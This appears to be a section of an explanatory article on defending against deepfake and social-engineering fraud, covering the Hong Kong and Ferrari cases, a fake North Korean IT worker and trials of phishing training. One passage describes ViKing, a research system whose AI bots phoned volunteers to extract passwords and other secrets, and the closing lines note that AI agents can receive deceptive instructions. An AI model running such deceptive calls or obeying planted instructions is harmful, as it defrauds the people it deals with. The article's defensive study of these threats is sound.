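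The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the call in advance and the employee never interacted with them. They ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. A question about shared knowledge would have been a good test, because a recording cannot answer. The fraudsters could have blamed a bad connection for not answering, but a call to head office before the first transfer would have exposed them.

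*Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports that in July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, told him to be ready to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and asked for "utmost discretion". A caller who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent then said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential. He wanted help with a currency transaction.

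The executive said he needed to identify the caller and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up. The book was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni.

| FAIK step | Hong Kong | Ferrari |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and feel | The employee was suspicious, but the video call reassured him | The executive was shocked, grew suspicious and did not comply |
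| Analyze the narrative | A finance chief wanted secret payments | A chief executive wanted help with a secret deal |
| Investigate claims and sources | The invitation to the call came from the same sender as the suspicious message | The phone number and profile picture were not Vigna's usual ones |
| Know, confirm and keep vigilant | The employee spoke to head office after paying | The executive asked about the book before doing anything |

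Both men had doubts. A video call settled the Hong Kong employee's doubts because it looked like a second channel, but it was part of the same fraud. The Ferrari executive asked for something that the fraudsters targeting him did not have.

The Ferrari executive also noticed slightly mechanical intonation, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* likewise mentions small inconsistencies in the caller's tone. So a tell helped him, although Carpenter now advises people not to depend on tells. With a better clone, he would have had only the strange number and request to alert him. Lepido's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment.

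### Could constant suspicion do harm?

People who learn to question every message may stop believing true ones. That would increase the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report evidence from several studies that public figures can gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. The effect was not confined to one party. These denials were less believable against video than against written reports, but that protection may weaken as people learn how easily anyone can fake a video.

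Carpenter told Fowler that he shares the worry. He told News 6 that his answer is "healthy skepticism without giving in to cynicism". He told Cyber Crime Junkies that his two questions are a horribly skeptical way to approach the digital world, and that nobody needs to ask them about cats jumping on trampolines.

He does not always keep to that balance. In the same News 6 interview he said "we do not know what's real and what's not", which viewers could easily take as a reason to believe nothing. He also offers no evidence that people who learn his framework still trust accurate reporting.

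Carpenter's framework does not lead people to disbelieve everything if they complete all its steps. Someone who finds that several reliable outlets have confirmed a surprising video has good reason to believe it. A person who dismisses a real recording as a deepfake has skipped the same steps as a person who shares a fake. Carpenter's questions apply equally to a politician who denies that a recording is real: what does he want the audience to believe, and who else can confirm it?

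## What should an organization do, and does training work?

A company can require staff to check a strange request before sending any money, whereas a family has to remember to check. Carpenter advises businesses to combine rules like this with staff training, but the evidence for the training is much weaker than his employer's advertising suggests.

### Approvals, incident plans and reporting

In his remarks to the SEC, Carpenter told businesses to train employees on AI deception, require more than one form of verification for risky transactions, and plan for deepfake fraud. He also recommended detection software as one layer of defense. He told Cyber Crime Junkies that companies should find the places where an extra step or a second person would slow a decision down. He admitted that this answer feels underwhelming to people hoping for something high-tech.

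For payments, the extra step can be a second approval, where one employee prepares a transfer and another has to release it. In the Hong Kong fraud, a second approver could have stopped the transfers, but only by contacting the finance chief independently, because a colleague who joined the video call would have seen the same convincing fakes.

Carpenter's incident plan covers how to assess a suspected fraud quickly, who examines the fake, and whom employees should alert. The plan should also include the bank's fraud number, since a bank is more likely to stop a transfer if it learns of the fraud early.

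Carpenter asks less of employees than of private individuals. In the KnowBe4 webinar, he said that staff who feel something is off should report it through a button in their email program, a help desk ticket or a phone call, and leave the investigation to the security team. The team can then warn everyone else who received the same message.

### The fake IT worker

Fraudsters may also apply for a job. In *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, KnowBe4's founder Sjouwerman (2024) describes how the company hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean operative. The man used an American's stolen identity, so the background check came back clear. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and he matched it in all four video interviews.

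KnowBe4 sent the new hire a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security software flagged it at 9:55 p.m. on July 15, 2024. He told the security team that he was fixing a slow router, then said he could not take a call. The team cut off the laptop at about 10:20. According to Sjouwerman, he gained no illegal access and took no data, partly because new employees at the company start with very limited access.

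Sjouwerman recommends comparing names, addresses and dates of birth across documents and not relying on email alone to check references. He also recommends treating a request to deliver a laptop somewhere other than the employee's home or workplace as a warning. He suggests asking remote workers about their work on camera, but this check is weaker because this man had already passed four video interviews. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that a candidate can also hide a phone while a chatbot listens to the questions and supplies answers.

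Grimes (2025), in *[NEW] KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee*, reported that the impostors were still applying to KnowBe4 despite the publicity. The podcast's host described a client with about 20 to 25 employees that judged 10 of its 15 remote interviews to be fraudulent.

### Practice deepfakes of the boss

In December 2025, KnowBe4 (2025) launched a tool that lets customers make training deepfakes of their own leaders. An administrator uploads a one- to two-minute video of an executive, confirms that the executive has given permission, and picks one of five scripts. The software takes about half an hour to clone the voice and change the mouth movements to match. In one video, a flattering manager asks for a private call, and the clip immediately reveals that it is fake. It then warns employees about vague compliments and requests to talk outside normal channels, and tells them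 to verify through a separate channel.

Customers cannot write their own scripts. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that someone could copy a clip out of the training platform and post it online. If a customer had scripted a fake of its finance chief announcing a merger, the clip could move markets. Fixed scripts reduce this danger but don't remove it. Anyone who cut off the reveal that the video is fake would still have a clip of an executive asking for a private call.

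The training gives mixed advice about tells. Its closing explanation fits Carpenter's current advice, but the product demonstration also pointed to visible flaws, and Carpenter said in the launch announcement that the tool would help employees recognize "subtle performance inconsistencies".

The reveal also comes before employees have to decide anything, so the video shows them what a deepfake can do but doesn't test how they would respond. To test that, a company would have to send a practice request and count how many employees called back to verify it. KnowBe4's announcement includes praise from anonymous customers but no data on how employees behaved.

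### Security culture

Carpenter has long argued, including in *Transformational Security Awareness*, that there is a gap between knowledge, intention and behavior: people may understand a rule, mean to follow it and still break it when they are busy. He therefore wants companies to make the safe action easy and to prompt people when they need it, both of which a reporting button does better than a yearly lecture.

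In *The Security Culture Playbook*, Carpenter and Roer apply this thinking to groups. They divide security culture, the ideas, customs and social behaviors that influence an organization's security, into seven dimensions:

- attitudes, or how employees feel about security
- behaviors, or what they actually do
- cognition, or what they understand
- communication, including how easily they can raise a problem
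- compliance with written policies
- norms, the unwritten rules of the group
- responsibilities, or how employees see their own role

KnowBe4 measures these dimensions with a survey that asks employees how much they agree with a set of statements, and scores each from 0 to 100. The survey can help a company decide what to examine, but people may say they would question a strange order and then obey it.

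Norms and communication matter most when an order seems to come from the chief executive. A junior accounts clerk who doubts the caller has to weigh the risk of paying a criminal against the risk of insulting the boss. If the last person who queried an order was told off, the clerk will probably pay. The Ferrari executive who challenged his caller was senior, but a clerk needs a rule to point to and the chief executive's assurance, given in advance, that nobody will get into trouble for calling back.

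KnowBe4's training advice partly reflects this. In *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, Grimes and Kraemer recommend that a senior executive sponsor the program and that extra training for people who fail tests not feel like punishment. Staff who fear punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes, and if they do, the security team hears about an attack too late.

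### Two large phishing trials

Researchers have studied training against phishing emails far more than training against deepfakes. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. The health system had randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a link in the emails saw a training page. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

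The trained groups' failure rate was on average just 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

Only employees who clicked saw a lesson. They ended more than half of the sessions within 10 seconds and completed just 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who did not finish. This could be because more conscientious employees are more likely to finish, but people who finished a page of plain text did no better afterward, which suggests that the interactive lesson may have helped.

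The employees also took a yearly security course from KnowBe4. Those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. Everyone had to take the course, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and the result could also mean that the benefit lasts more than a year. However, they cite earlier research in which gains on security quizzes disappeared within months.

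A second randomized trial, reported in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), involved 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Some watched lectures, some also did interactive exercises, and some had no training until afterward. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference to clicking or reporting. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so chance could shift its click rate by nearly three percentage points. The trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

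### KnowBe4's own figures

KnowBe4 (2026) reports much more impressive numbers, with 33.2% of employees falling for a simulated phishing email before training, 20.1% after 90 days and 4.2% after a year. The announcement gives the reduction as 79%, but a fall from 33.2% to 4.2% is a reduction of 87%, which is the figure on the company's page for its *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026).

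The company has no comparison group that received the same tests without training. In the 2023 edition of the report, which Grimes and Kraemer reproduce, the starting figure covered all users, while the later figures covered only those who had received training. The difficulty of the emails can also change the result, so an organization could improve its score by sending easier tests. When KnowBe4's software chose test emails to suit each user, 7.1% failed, compared with 2.7% when administrators chose them or the system picked at random.

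Grimes and Kraemer's other data show a smaller improvement. Among 32.6 million users, 12.8% failed their first recorded test and 8.2% failed their latest, a fall of about a third. Grimes and Kraemer credit frequent testing with the best results, but the groups differed from the start. Of the users who went on to be tested weekly, 9.0% failed their first test, compared with 13.9% of those tested less than once a quarter. Companies that test weekly may simply take security more seriously in general.

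### What click rates leave out

Grimes replied to the San Diego trial in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, acknowledging that he is biased because he works for KnowBe4. He objected that such studies never run training as the company recommends, with lessons and tests at least monthly. The objection has some merit, since the San Diego employees were tested monthly but only those who clicked got a lesson beyond the yearly course. Grimes and Kraemer also complain that critical studies are short and small next to KnowBe4's database. Habits may take longer than eight months to form, but the database has no untrained group for comparison, and its size does not make up for that.

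Trainers can also argue that click rates miss the benefit of reporting. One employee may click while another alerts the security team in time to protect everyone else. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, but Rozema and Davis did. Across their combinations of email and training group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of cases. Reporting is therefore valuable, even though training did not measurably increase it. Reporting offers less protection when a scammer uses a cloned voice to call a single finance clerk, because nobody else receives the call.

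### Warnings before an AI phone scam

An experiment with AI callers gives more encouraging results. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built ViKing, a system that holds phone conversations by itself (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). They paid 240 online participants to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls, one from a bot trying to extract a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Four groups of 60 got increasingly strong warnings beforehand.

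| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Gave away the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Also, examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also, the company has suffered phone scams before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Examples of what to protect were associated with a 20-point drop, while news of earlier scams was associated with a further drop of only five points, which could be chance. Specific instructions may therefore be more useful than general warnings. Of the 116 volunteers who kept the secret, 48 stalled the caller, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Some who refused cited company policy, which gives a nervous clerk an excuse to say no.

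The volunteers had heard the warning only minutes earlier, so the experiment tested a fresh reminder rather than training taken months before. They also had nothing of their own to lose. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random. The bots used stock voices, so none sounded like a boss or colleague. Even so, a third of the most strongly warned group gave the secret away.

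### Training people to judge media

Some trials have tested training against deepfakes directly. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfakes from real images by up to 13 percentage points, without making them distrust the real ones.

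The results of such training depend on what people are tested on afterward. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), volunteers got better at judging deepfake videos after feedback, but they saw the same videos both times and may just have remembered the answers. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes a sounder test of training on fake faces, in which people judged new images afterward. All three experiments concern the skill of spotting fakes, which Carpenter now tells people not to depend on. An employee could get much better at it without becoming more likely to call the boss back to check a request.

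Carpenter told the SEC about a one-hour course that raised older adults' accuracy at judging whether news was true or fake from 64% to 85%. The study, Moore and Hancock's *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (2022), appeared in *Scientific Reports*, although Carpenter said it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Participants judged news headlines, not deepfakes or requests for money.

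The 143 people who took the course had chosen to do so. A comparison group of 238, recruited separately, went from 55% to 57%. Because people were not randomly assigned, the course-takers' motivation could explain part of their gain. The result still held when they were compared with people in the comparison group who said they would have liked to take the course. Moore and Hancock surveyed people right after the course, so they could not tell whether the improvement lasted.

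Most of the gain came from true headlines, which people who took the course judged correctly 52% of the time before it and 88% after. Their accuracy on false headlines rose from 75% to 82%. The course made people less suspicious of accurate news, which partly answers the worry that teaching people about deception makes them cynical. The share of headlines that participants said they had looked up also rose, from 4% to 71%. They had learned to check, which is closer to what Carpenter wants than getting better at spotting fakes.

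### Controls that do not depend on alertness

Ho and colleagues conclude that a company with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protections. They suggest physical security keys for logging in, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both can protect an account even after an employee believes a fake message.

Grimes answers that companies need trained staff because social engineering keeps getting past technical defenses. That is a fair point about filters that try to block a message before anyone sees it, but it applies less to controls that work after someone has been fooled. At KnowBe4, which trains other companies to spot deception, the fake worker got through four interviews, and security software and restricted access then contained him.

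A security key cannot stop an employee from willingly sending money to a criminal. A banking system can provide similar protection for payments by refusing large transfers without a second approver and delaying the first payment to any new account. The approver can still approve a payment without checking it, so staff need to learn what the approval is for. This training is less ambitious than teaching people to recognize deception, since employees only have to know the procedure and feel free to use it.

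In 2026 Carpenter extended his advice to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as answering email or paying invoices. Like a clerk, an agent can receive a deceptive instruction, and a payment limit enforced by the bank applies to both.
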